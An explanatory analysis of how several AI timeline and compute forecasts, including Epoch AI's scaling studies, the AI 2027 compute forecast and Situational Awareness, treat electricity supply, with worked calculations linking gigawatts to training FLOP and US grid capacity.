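# How AI timeline and compute forecasts treat electricity supply

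## How electricity enters a forecast of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing software as well as the best human programmers. Most quantitative forecasts depend on a forecast of computing power, because models have improved fairly regularly as developers have trained them with more computation. Computing power needs electricity, and the amounts have grown quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of chips that drew about 22 megawatts. The Memphis data centre where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, drew around 150 megawatts at its peak. Both figures are from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI (the US electricity industry's research institute) and the research organisation Epoch AI. By 2025, companies were developing training clusters of 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000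 megawatts).

A forecast of AI progress can be right about chips, money and methods and still get the dates wrong if the electricity comes late. Four forecasts, or families of forecasts, deal with this differently. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines how large a training run the available power, chips and data would allow. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the computing power behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), covers the industrial effort that ever larger clusters would take. The oldest is the biological-anchors model, set out in a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that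 changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### The chain from electricity to a date

All four use some or all of the same chain of reasoning. Electricity runs chips, and chips running for some months carry out a training run. A run's size is its total number of operations, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The largest run at any given time is the frontier training run. Researchers also find better methods, so the same capability takes less computing power each year; this is algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. The last step is a claim that a certain amount of effective compute will produce a certain capability, which can be combined with a growth rate for effective compute to forecast a date.

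Electricity directly affects only the early links, which are engineering, while the last link is closer to conjecture. In Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimates that computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2) and that algorithmic efficiency adds another half. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. At those rates, half of the yearly growth in effective compute would continue even if computing power stopped growing, provided researchers could keep finding better methods without more chips. Dean gives a reason to doubt that they could. He expects the leading company to raise the share of its computing power used for research experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, because experiments become the bottleneck once AI does much of the research labour.

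### What one gigawatt yields

The link between power and training compute is an identity:

training FLOP = power × operations per joule × utilisation × duration

Power in watts is joules per second, so multiplying power by duration in seconds gives energy in joules. Operations per joule is the number of arithmetic operations the hardware could do with each joule at its rated peak. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a real run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

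Take the H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI puts its full demand, with servers and cooling, at 1,700 watts, its peak speed at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and utilisation at 40%. The rest is own calculation from those inputs:

- 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ÷ 1,700 watts ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² operations per joule.
- 1 GW ÷ 1,700 watts ≈ 590,000 chips.
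- 100 days = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
- 10⁹ watts × 1.18 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is about 200 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. With 16-bit numbers, which the H100 processes at half the speed, the total is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The identity gives the right compute for a real training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, in 16-bit format, with an installed demand of 27 MW. At 40% utilisation, those inputs give 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (own calculation), which matches Epoch AI's figure for the run. The identity also comes close to Epoch AI's projection for 2030, in which 5 GW for 100 days, with hardware four times as efficient, yields about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Scaling up the worked example gives 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a utilisation of 35% would account for the difference.

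The terms multiply, so an increase in one can offset a decrease in another. A developer with half the power can train the same model by running twice as long, though Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed a year, because developers will want to start again with better methods. Dean assumes that utilisation also varies, from 35% in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, to 20% in the post-training that follows. He expects post-training to come to use most of the training budget, in which case a gigawatt would yield fewer FLOP than the example suggests.

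The identity also holds for growth factors, so growth in power equals growth in training compute divided by the product of growth in hardware efficiency and growth in training duration. EPRI puts growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and assumes that efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year and duration will increase by 10–20%. The middle of those ranges gives 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold growth in power each year (own calculation), which is within the range of 2.2 to 2.9 that Epoch AI reports from the full model. If power stopped growing, training compute could still rise by 1.42 × 1.15, or about 1.6-fold a year, for as long as chips kept improving and runs kept getting longer at those rates.

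### What a gigawatt figure counts

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI and electricity comes from using different measures. Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate at which electricity is generated or used, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the total over a period. Running at 1 GW for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Installed capacity is also higher than average output, because wind, sun, water and demand vary. US power stations could in principle deliver about 1,200 GW, but in 2023 they generated 4,178 TWh, which Epoch AI converts to an average of 477 GW.

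A share of "US power" therefore depends on whether it is measured against annual generation or installed capacity. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the 876 TWh used by a 100 GW cluster running all year with annual US production of about 4,250 TWh and gets more than 20%. The same cluster is 8% of installed capacity (own calculation, 100 ÷ 1,200). Dean divides by installed capacity, which is one reason his percentages are so much lower. Sources also do not always label the two measures reliably. A note in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the United States around 500 GW of "total power capacity", which is consistent with average output.

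Data centres also use less power on average than they are rated for. Experts told Epoch AI that data centres consume 40 to 50% of their rated capacity on average, and Dominion, the largest utility in northern Virginia's data-centre cluster, put the figure at 60%. Converting a forecast in TWh to capacity therefore means calculating the average power and then dividing it by the share of capacity used. Goldman Sachs projected that US data centres would use 400 TWh in 2030, which is about 46 GW on average and roughly 90 GW of capacity if sites run at half their rating (own calculation). EPRI's figures for training runs are peak demand for the whole data centre, which will probably not draw that much around the clock.

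Then there is the question of where the meter sits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the power of a server from that of all the computing equipment on a site, known as IT power. Together with the 2024 analysis it gives these values for an H100:

| What the figure includes | Watts per H100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 700 | Epoch AI (2024) |
| The chip and its share of the server | 1,275 | Epoch AI (2026) |
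| All computing equipment (IT power) | about 1,450 | Epoch AI (2026) |
| The whole site, with cooling and power distribution | about 1,700 | Epoch AI (2024) |

Companies seldom specify whether their power figures cover only IT equipment or whole sites. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this was IT power. The company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s if the figure was for IT power, or just over 1 million if it was for whole sites.

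Forecasters often count hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), an amount of AI hardware with the processing performance of one H100. The power needed per H100e varies by chip. Nvidia's later GB200 needs about 2,090 watts of IT power and has the performance of 2.53 H100s, so it needs about 830 watts per H100e, compared with 1,450 for the H100 (own calculation). A gigawatt of GB200s therefore does about three-quarters more computing than a gigawatt of H100s.

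The last source of confusion is whether a power figure covers one training run, one company or the whole world. A training run uses part of one company's chips, and that company has part of the world's. For 2030, Epoch AI expects 4 to 16 GW for the largest single run and finds more than 100 GW plausible for all AI worldwide. Dean's figures for December 2027 are about 10 GW for the leading company and 60 GW for the world. An essay in Friedman's newsletter attributed 100 million H100e and a continuous draw of 70 GW to the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*. A reader replied that the forecast put the world total at 80 million H100e, of which the company used 18%. That is about 14 million, so the essay overstated the company's chips by a factor of seven (own calculation).

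### Ceiling, result, obstacle or price

The four forecasts give electricity different roles. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis treats it as a limit, estimating how many gigawatts a developer could obtain by 2030 and calculating the largest training run that power could support. Dean forecast chip production first and then "backed out" the power that the chips would draw. Aschenbrenner treats electricity as an obstacle to overcome. He extrapolates the largest cluster to about 100 GW around 2030 and argues that US natural gas and looser regulation could make that much power available. Cotra's model includes electricity only implicitly, as part of the price of compute, which it measures in FLOP per dollar.

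These choices determine how a power shortage would affect each forecast. If a forecast treats power supply as a ceiling, fewer gigawatts directly reduce the size of the training run. Dean calculates power from chips, so his chip numbers would stay the same even if the grid could supply only half the power they need. Like Dean's forecast, the 2025 white paper projects demand, and Epoch AI notes that it did not model supply limits in detail. Aschenbrenner treats a shortage as a failure of policy, and his dates hold if the policy succeeds.

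Of the four ways to include electricity in a forecast, treating it as a price makes the forecast least sensitive to supply. Epoch AI estimated that a developer who paid for all the gas-fired plants and fuel to power its H100s would add only about 20% to its hardware costs. That is a minor correction in a model based on spending, and it doesn't account for the wait to connect a new power plant to the grid, which Epoch AI says has recently averaged five years in the US.

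### What each forecast dates

The forecasts also have different endpoints.

- Epoch AI dates a feasible training run, one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Whether anyone will pay for it is a separate question, and the analysts describe what it could do only by analogy, as a jump in scale like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
- *AI 2027* dates an automated coder, in March 2027, with superhuman AI researchers and then superintelligence following before the end of that year.
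- *Situational Awareness* dates artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, which Aschenbrenner calls "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The trillion-dollar cluster of about 2030 is a separate milestone.
- The biological-anchors model dates the year in which the computing power for transformative AI becomes attainable, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* summarises it. Epoch AI's related Direct Approach model gives a probability, year by year, that someone trains such a system.

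The delay caused by a power shortfall, the gap between the power that a forecast's computing growth needs and the power that AI data centres receive, depends on which AI milestone is being forecast. In Dean's projection, a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for 2030, finishes in March 2027, so a shortage that began in 2029 would not affect it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* says that Cotra's estimate of the computing power that transformative AI requires spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, a range that makes halving the power supply a small change by comparison.

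The compute delay is how much later a given amount of computing power arrives because of an electricity shortage, and the date shift is how much later a given capability arrives as a result. Suppose Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster came in 2033 instead of 2030, a compute delay of three years. He thinks AGI will likely need only a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, and that the trillion-dollar cluster may be for superintelligence. The date shift for AGI could then be zero. For superintelligence it could be the full three years, or less if AGI systems had found better methods in the meantime.

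## Epoch AI: power as the first ceiling on training runs

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether AI training could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years at that rate would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data, and time, since some training steps must happen in sequence. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030 and that power is most likely to be the first limit. Its ranges are 80% confidence intervals, and it considered only runs in the United States.

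### How much power the 2030 run would need

The calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with its 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. With Meta's hardware and methods it would need 135 GW (own calculation, 5,000 × 27 MW), more than a quarter of average US electricity output. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring that down:

- **Better hardware, a factor of 4.** The computing speed that AI chips deliver per watt grew by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024, and six more years of that growth make a factor of roughly 4.
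- **Shorter numbers, a factor of 2.** Epoch AI expected developers to switch from the 16-bit numbers used for Llama to 8-bit numbers by 2030. It left out a further switch to 4-bit numbers as too uncertain.
- **Longer runs, a factor of 3.** Training runs had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. Llama took 72 days, so a factor of 3 means about seven months.

Together these make a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is between 5 and 6 GW. Epoch AI put the demand at 6 GW.

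The factor for longer runs is the least certain because it depends on developers' choices. If runs stayed at 72 days and the other two factors held, the same computation would need about 17 GW (own calculation).

### How much power one developer could get

On the supply side, Epoch AI worked down from all US data centres to a single training run.

1. **Capacity in 2024: 40 GW.** US data centres drew a little over 20 GW on average, which at 40 to 60% of their rating means a capacity of 33 to 50 GW.
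2. **Capacity in 2030: 90 GW.** This assumes growth of 15% a year.
3. **Left for AI: 30 GW.** Websites, ordinary cloud computing and other uses had about 37 GW. At 8% growth a year they would need 60 GW by 2030.
4. **Left for the largest company: 10 GW.** Epoch AI's best guess was that one company would hold 33% of AI capacity.
5. **Left for one training run: 8 GW.** The company could devote 80% of its capacity to training at the start of a large run.

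The 15% in step 2 is a middle value. Dominion was planning for 10 to 15% a year, a smaller Virginia utility expected 17%, and Goldman Sachs projected 15% for the country. Actual growth was about 20% a year between 2019 and 2023, according to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, and the industry's plans for 2024 and 2025 implied 32%. Epoch AI considered 10 to 30% a year achievable.

Step 3 assigns AI the capacity left over after other uses, so slower growth in total capacity would cut AI's capacity by a much larger percentage than the total. Reaching the 30 GW, ten times what AI data centres had at the end of 2023 (3 GW), would take growth of 47% a year. Cloud companies could also give AI more than the remainder if it earned them more than their other business. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the central estimate.

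The company share in step 4 comes from data on chips, which were easier to find than data on each company's power. Google had the largest stock at the start of 2024, between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. Epoch AI then applied Google's share of the world's chips to US power, which is reasonable only if Google's share of US capacity is similar. The 80% in step 5 follows from the growth rate. If running existing models in 2030 takes as much computing as training did in 2029, and training in 2030 takes four times as much, then training gets 80% of the total.

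On these central values the largest developer would have 8 GW for a run that needs 6 GW, a margin of one third.

### One campus or several

Epoch AI expected the largest campus in 2030 to have 1 to 5 GW, enough for runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so no single site was likely to supply 8 GW. The low end is close to Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre. The high end comes from press reports about Stargate, a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were then discussing. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that the country had sites for 1 GW but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard.

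Building next to a power station avoids some of the wait for a grid connection, but few stations are large enough. Only about 27 US plants had more than 2.5 GW of capacity, and their owners had probably sold much of the output under long-term contracts. A campus that draws on the grid faces a regional limit. Northern Virginia has the country's largest concentration of data centres, almost 300, with a combined peak capacity of 5 GW. Epoch AI expected that capacity to reach about 10 GW by 2030, and doubted that any one campus would exceed the region's total.

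A 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To finish sooner, a developer would have to link several data centres. Epoch AI estimated that such a network could have 2 to 45 GW, which would allow runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range is wide because current capacity, growth rates and the largest company's share are all uncertain. Even 45 GW is less than half of the 100 GW that Aschenbrenner projects for a cluster in about the same year.

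### Power against chips, data and latency

Epoch AI calculated the largest run that each of the other three constraints would allow in the same way.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
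| Latency | at most nine months of consecutive steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The chip estimate depends mainly on the production of memory and the packaging that joins it to processors. Its median is 100 million H100e, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times what the trend requires. Tokens are the pieces of text, or the equivalent in images and video, that a model learns from. Latency matters because a model has to finish one batch before starting the next. Signals need a minimum time to travel between chips, so only a limited number of batches fit into nine months.

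Power has the lowest estimated range at both ends, but the ranges for power, chips and data overlap considerably, so chips or data could turn out to be scarcer. Epoch AI also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production. Many companies can build power stations, and the United States has added 100 GW before, whereas a few specialised firms make nearly all advanced chips.

These are all estimates of what is feasible, and Epoch AI gives no date for transformative AI. An appendix on how much people might pay for it comes closest. If full automation would otherwise arrive in 30 years, and people discount the future at 2% a year, getting it in 20 years would be worth giving up 26% of consumption every year until then. Both the 30-year and 20-year figures are illustrative.

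### A deliberately cautious supply estimate

Epoch AI assumed that the power supply would not grow beyond what utilities and independent analysts projected, and called this assumption conservative. Utilities project the demand they expect, which can be well below what they could build. Their projections can also be far off. Georgia Power once said that it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier, because of new data centres and factories. The 8 GW figure is therefore better read as what a developer would get if nobody made an unusual effort.

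Cost is not the reason for the caution. Epoch AI estimated that new gas plants and their fuel would have added 20% to hardware costs in 2024 and would add about 40% by 2030, because computing per dollar was doubling every two years and computing per watt only every three. Over six years, a dollar would come to buy 8 times as much computing, and each unit of computing would need a quarter of the power, so a dollar's worth of chips would need twice as much power. The 40% is probably too high, since it assumes that the gas plants capture their carbon dioxide and that electricity costs about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double what data centres were paying. Epoch AI thought power would remain affordable at this price up to about 100 GW, beyond which expansion would take an unprecedented effort.

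Epoch AI was cautious because of the grid. Developers can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a transmission line typically takes about ten and often faces political opposition. A new plant also has to join a queue for a grid connection, and the transformers can take up to two years to arrive. The queue contained 1,480 GW of projects, more than the country's total installed capacity, but Epoch AI was unsure how much the queue matters because developers withdraw most of them.

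Gas has the best precedent, because the United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. More gas plants would need more drilling and pipelines, and NextEra's chief executive considered pipelines an obstacle. Google and Microsoft had also promised to become carbon neutral by 2030, which would discourage them from using gas unless they abandoned the promise. AI companies could not simply outbid other customers for existing power either, because state commissions oversee what utilities charge.

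Epoch AI nonetheless expected that a developer who planned three to five years ahead could get much more power. For a run in 2030, the developer would have to start planning between 2025 and 2027.

### The 2025 forecast of demand

EPRI and Epoch AI updated the demand estimates in a white paper published in August 2025. They project that the largest training run's power demand will rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The earlier estimate of 6 GW is towards the lower end of the 2030 range.

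Power demand could now be much higher because the researchers no longer expected training runs to keep lengthening as fast, so more of the growth in computing would have to come from larger clusters. Durations had grown by 26% a year among notable models and about 50% a year among the largest, and many runs had passed 100 days. Earlier research had found that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later, with better chips and methods, would have a better model by the same date. The paper assumes slower growth of 10 to 20% a year, and at the midpoint of that range, runs would last about 200 days in 2030.

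EPRI and Epoch AI note, however, that a company that can't extend its training runs might settle for a smaller run instead of building a larger cluster. The limit on duration would then slow the growth of computing and leave power demand on its old path. The two organizations therefore also extrapolate the historical trend, in which power demand grows 2.2-fold a year and ends near the bottom of the range.

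The paper forecasts demand, not supply, so it leaves open whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. Epoch AI's summary refers readers to the 2024 analysis for the power bottleneck. The central supply estimate in that analysis was 8 GW, so the upper half of the new range forecasts how much power developers would want, with no matching estimate of how much they could get.

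The 2024 analysis estimated from utilities' plans that 30 GW would be available for all US AI data centres in 2030, while the 2025 paper uses chips and spending to project demand of more than 50 GW, up from about 5 GW. One of the 2025 estimates is based on Nvidia's chips. The total computing power of installed chips was growing 2.3-fold a year and their efficiency 1.4-fold, so their power needs were growing by about 64% a year. At that rate, demand would rise from 10 GW worldwide to 120 GW in 2030, and the paper assigns half of that to the United States. If both the 2024 and 2025 totals were right, AI would be at least 20 GW short (own calculation). If AI did get 50 GW and the largest training run used 26% of it, the same share as in the 2024 derivation, that run could draw 13 GW (own calculation).

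### Spreading one run over many sites

Power for a very large training run might be easier to find in small amounts at many sites. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* worked through the example of a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites in a ring. With the Nvidia hardware of the time, the network could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days.

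Each site would hold a complete copy of the model, process its own share of each batch, and calculate how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The sites would then combine their results and all make the same update before starting the next batch. The method works only if combining the results takes much less time than processing the batch.

- The example is a model with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data, in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. That makes about 1.8 million updates, and finishing them in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
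- A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.
- Sending an update for every parameter takes about 190 milliseconds over a link that carries 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second. That is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.
- The total is about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time per batch. Even if the chips did nothing while they waited, the run would take at most five days longer.

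The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centres, excluding servers.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, because larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, whereas the largest batches used for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, had 63 million. Google has used the method to train Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has used it to train a much smaller model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

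The power supply in the example is less convincing than the network. The spare capacity that Epoch AI lists for the 23 plants adds up to 10.03 GW (own calculation), and the run would need nearly all of it. That figure is also an annual average. Some of the plants run mainly when demand on the local grid peaks, when they have little or nothing to spare. The data centres would then have to cut back, which is expensive for anyone who has spent $150 billion on servers. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available and uses them to indicate how much power might be found nearby.

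A single large campus would still be simpler. It would have fewer connections that can fail, need permits from fewer authorities, and suit any future training method that needs more communication between chips. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest sites they can and to spread out only when they have to, which it thinks will happen above about 10 GW. At that scale the grid becomes a constraint, since even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. The sites could also be larger and fewer than in the example. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a 10 GW run as ten blocks of about a gigawatt each.

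Spreading a training run across several sites avoids the power limit at any one site but does not raise the limit on total power. The 2024 analysis already assumed that developers could do this, and its central estimate was still 8 GW.

### The case that power is a weaker bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) responds to the common argument that China will win the race to advanced AI because it can build power stations and the United States can't. Total US electricity supply has barely grown for decades, but Epoch AI answers that demand had barely grown either. If supply had been holding demand back, prices should have risen, but they had stayed roughly flat for twenty years after adjusting for inflation.

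Epoch AI expects US AI data centres to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and tests whether supply could meet a higher demand of 100 GW. It considers three main sources of power.

**Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens plan to build turbines with a total capacity of more than 200 GW by 2030. Grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity during peak demand. Data centre developers who need power sooner can buy smaller turbines derived from jet engines, which take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for large, efficient plants. The smaller turbines can cost over 50% more.

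**Solar.** The United States installed about 40 GW of solar capacity in 2024. Five more years at that rate would add 200 GW, which Epoch AI divides by five to get 40 GW of data-centre capacity, partly because solar panels don't generate power all the time. Off-grid solar parks with batteries and some gas could add much more, but nobody was yet planning a gigawatt-scale data centre that would run mainly on solar power.

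Grids are built for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, and have power to spare the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to use less in those hours, an arrangement called demand response, can connect without new power stations. One study found room for 76 GW of new demand if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee.

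Epoch AI concludes that the United States will quite likely have enough power for AI until 2030, and that shortages will add "months — but not years" to construction times. It reasons that the chips in current frontier data centres cost about ten times as much as the power, so a company that can afford the chips can afford to pay three times the usual price for electricity. The 2024 analysis put the cost of power higher, at 40% of the cost of the chips, but that was an estimate for 2030 and included carbon capture.

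The gas and solar figures include power that would go to other customers. Most of the turbines will probably go to other countries, since US customers provided only 20 to 40% of the manufacturers' revenue. If US customers received the same share of the 200 GW, and 80% of that were reliable at peak times, the United States would gain 32 to 64 GW (own calculation). Adding 40 GW of solar brings the total to 72 to 104 GW for all new uses, from factories to electric cars. Data centres could reach 100 GW only at the top of that range, and only by taking almost all of the new power. Demand response would add 76 GW, raising the total to 148 to 180 GW, comfortably above 100 GW. The more moderate 30 to 80 GW leaves more room, but the 100 GW case depends on demand response or on US customers getting a larger share of the turbines than they have so far.

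Demand response is also the least tested of the three. Epoch AI concedes that the study may be too optimistic and that it's hard to know what would happen at close to 100 GW. Technology companies and data-centre operators objected when PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a scheme that could become compulsory. Sources also disagree about how easily AI work can stop and start. *The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares training to an industrial process that is always on, with thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Epoch AI replies that large training runs already have to stop whenever chips fail, and that operators cope well with this. Planned cuts of a few dozen hours a year should be easier to handle than random failures, though the chips would bring in no revenue while idle.

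Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* raises a different objection. It accepts that America has enough electricity but argues that the problem is getting it to the data centres. Epoch AI partly agrees, but expects companies to get around slow grid connections by generating their own power. The October study gave a less optimistic view of off-grid generation, describing it as a stopgap. It said no planned AI data centre was known to have more than 1 GW of it, because anything larger would need major infrastructure such as a big gas pipeline.

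The AI developer Anthropic expects demand to rise sooner. It estimates that the US AI sector will need at least 50 GW by 2028 and considers the country's energy system unprepared for growth that fast. An earlier deadline would weaken Epoch AI's argument more than a higher total in 2030 would, because much of the new turbine capacity arrives only in 2028 or later, and GE Vernova had already sold its output into 2028.

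The article gives no calculation for the delay of "months". Even a delay of that length would matter, because at fourfold growth a year, a six-month delay halves the size of the training run on a given date (own calculation). The argument about money also covers only developers, who may be willing to pay almost anything for power. Utilities have to build lines and substations that take decades to pay off. As Epoch AI noted in October, they worry that demand for AI will fall or that a young company such as OpenAI will go bankrupt, and they are reluctant to sign very large contracts.

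## AI 2027: power calculated from the chip forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, first projects how many AI chips the world can make by December 2027, who will use them and for what. It then projects how much electricity those chips will draw, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 analysis starts from power.

### How many chips the world can make

Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Part of the growth comes from better chips, with performance per unit of chip area rising 1.35-fold a year, in line with the historical trend. Dean calls this measure chip efficiency. It is separate from energy efficiency, which improves more slowly. The rest of the growth comes from making more chips, with total chip area growing 1.65-fold a year.

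To get the 1.65, Dean looked for the stage of production that would limit output first. As in Epoch AI's analysis, the limits were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, had plenty of capacity to produce the silicon itself. AI chips used at most 3% of its relevant production lines in 2023, and Dean thought they would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if output doubled every year.

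Packaging and memory capacity had both expanded 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and the largest memory supplier, SK Hynix, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean guessed that the industry would beat those plans and double its capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gave roughly the rate the companies had announced. He expected silicon to become the limit after 2027 and growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25-fold a year.

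The leading company's computing power grows faster, at 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the world's chips also rises. Dean used the example of OpenAI, which had about 5% of the world's stock, or 460,000 H100e, at the end of 2024. The forecast puts the leader at 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027. The company would own only 6% of the world's chips and rent the others it used from cloud providers such as Microsoft. So a power shortage that slowed growth in the world total might slow the leader less, if it could outbid other customers for the chips that had power.

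### From chips to gigawatts

The power forecast follows from the chip forecast and an estimate of watts per H100e.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in the year (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at the end of the year (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Data-centre power per H100e (watts) | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Power for the world stock (GW) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

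Power per H100e falls because newer chips do more computation per joule. Dean gives the H100 a peak of 1,000 watts, well below Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per H100, which covers the whole site. In his forecast, Nvidia's B200 uses 1,700 watts and has 2.5 times the H100's performance, while its successor, the R200, uses about 3,300 watts and has six times the performance. This works out to 680 watts per H100e for the B200 and 550 for the R200 (own calculation). The R200 figure was a projection because the chip was not yet in production.

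The 60 million H100e made in 2027 need 33 GW at 550 watts each, and adding the 29 GW for chips installed earlier gives the 62 GW in the table (own calculation). Multiplying all 100 million H100e by 550 watts gives 55 GW, which is too low because that wattage describes only the chips made in 2027. For earlier years, the same sum is 1 to 3.5 GW higher than the table's figure. Retired chips would explain the difference, because Dean assumes that chips last about four years.

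Under AI 2027's chip forecast, the world's AI data centres would need 6 GW more power in 2025, another 14 GW in 2026 and another 33 GW in 2027 (own calculation). Over half of the power in use at the end of the forecast would therefore have to come online in its last year.

Dean forecast 18 million H100e and 15 GW for the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports more than 15 million H100e, needing more than 10 GW, in January 2026, so his chip forecast was at worst slightly high. His power forecast is harder to judge, since other estimates for the same date go up to about 30 GW, probably because they count different things.

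Dean assigns about 10 GW of the 62 GW to the leading company and 50 GW to the United States. The US figure may be high. *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario, puts about 70% of the world's AI computing power in the United States, and 70% of 62 GW is about 43 GW (own calculation).

The chip numbers do not depend on how much power is available. If AI data centres could get only 45 GW worldwide by the end of 2027, the table would still show 100 million H100e, although about 30 million of the newest would have no electricity (own calculation, 17 GW ÷ 550 watts). The scenario's story makes the same assumption, since China builds a giant computing site and then needs at least another year to get enough chips to fill it.

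### Whether 50 GW is a small share

Dean notes that 50 GW would be around 3.5% of US power capacity, which he expects to grow from 1,280 GW to 1,350 GW by the end of 2027. The leading company's 10 GW would be about 0.8%. These shares of installed capacity make the demand look easier to absorb than shares of average output would. 50 GW is about 10% of average US output, which is 477 GW (own calculation).

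That comparison in turn somewhat overstates AI's share, because 50 GW is peak demand. If AI data centres averaged 60% of their peak, they would use about 6% of US output (own calculation). The average may well be higher than 60%, since owners lose money whenever the chips sit idle.

Whether the power could be ready in time depends more on the growth in demand than on the total, so neither percentage is much help in judging it. If the US share of the world's AI power stayed the same, US AI data centres would need roughly 42 GW more in December 2027 than in early 2025. Dean's figures for US capacity rise by only 70 GW, so AI would take about 60% of the net increase (own calculation). Part of the increase is solar, which delivers only a fraction of its rated capacity on average.

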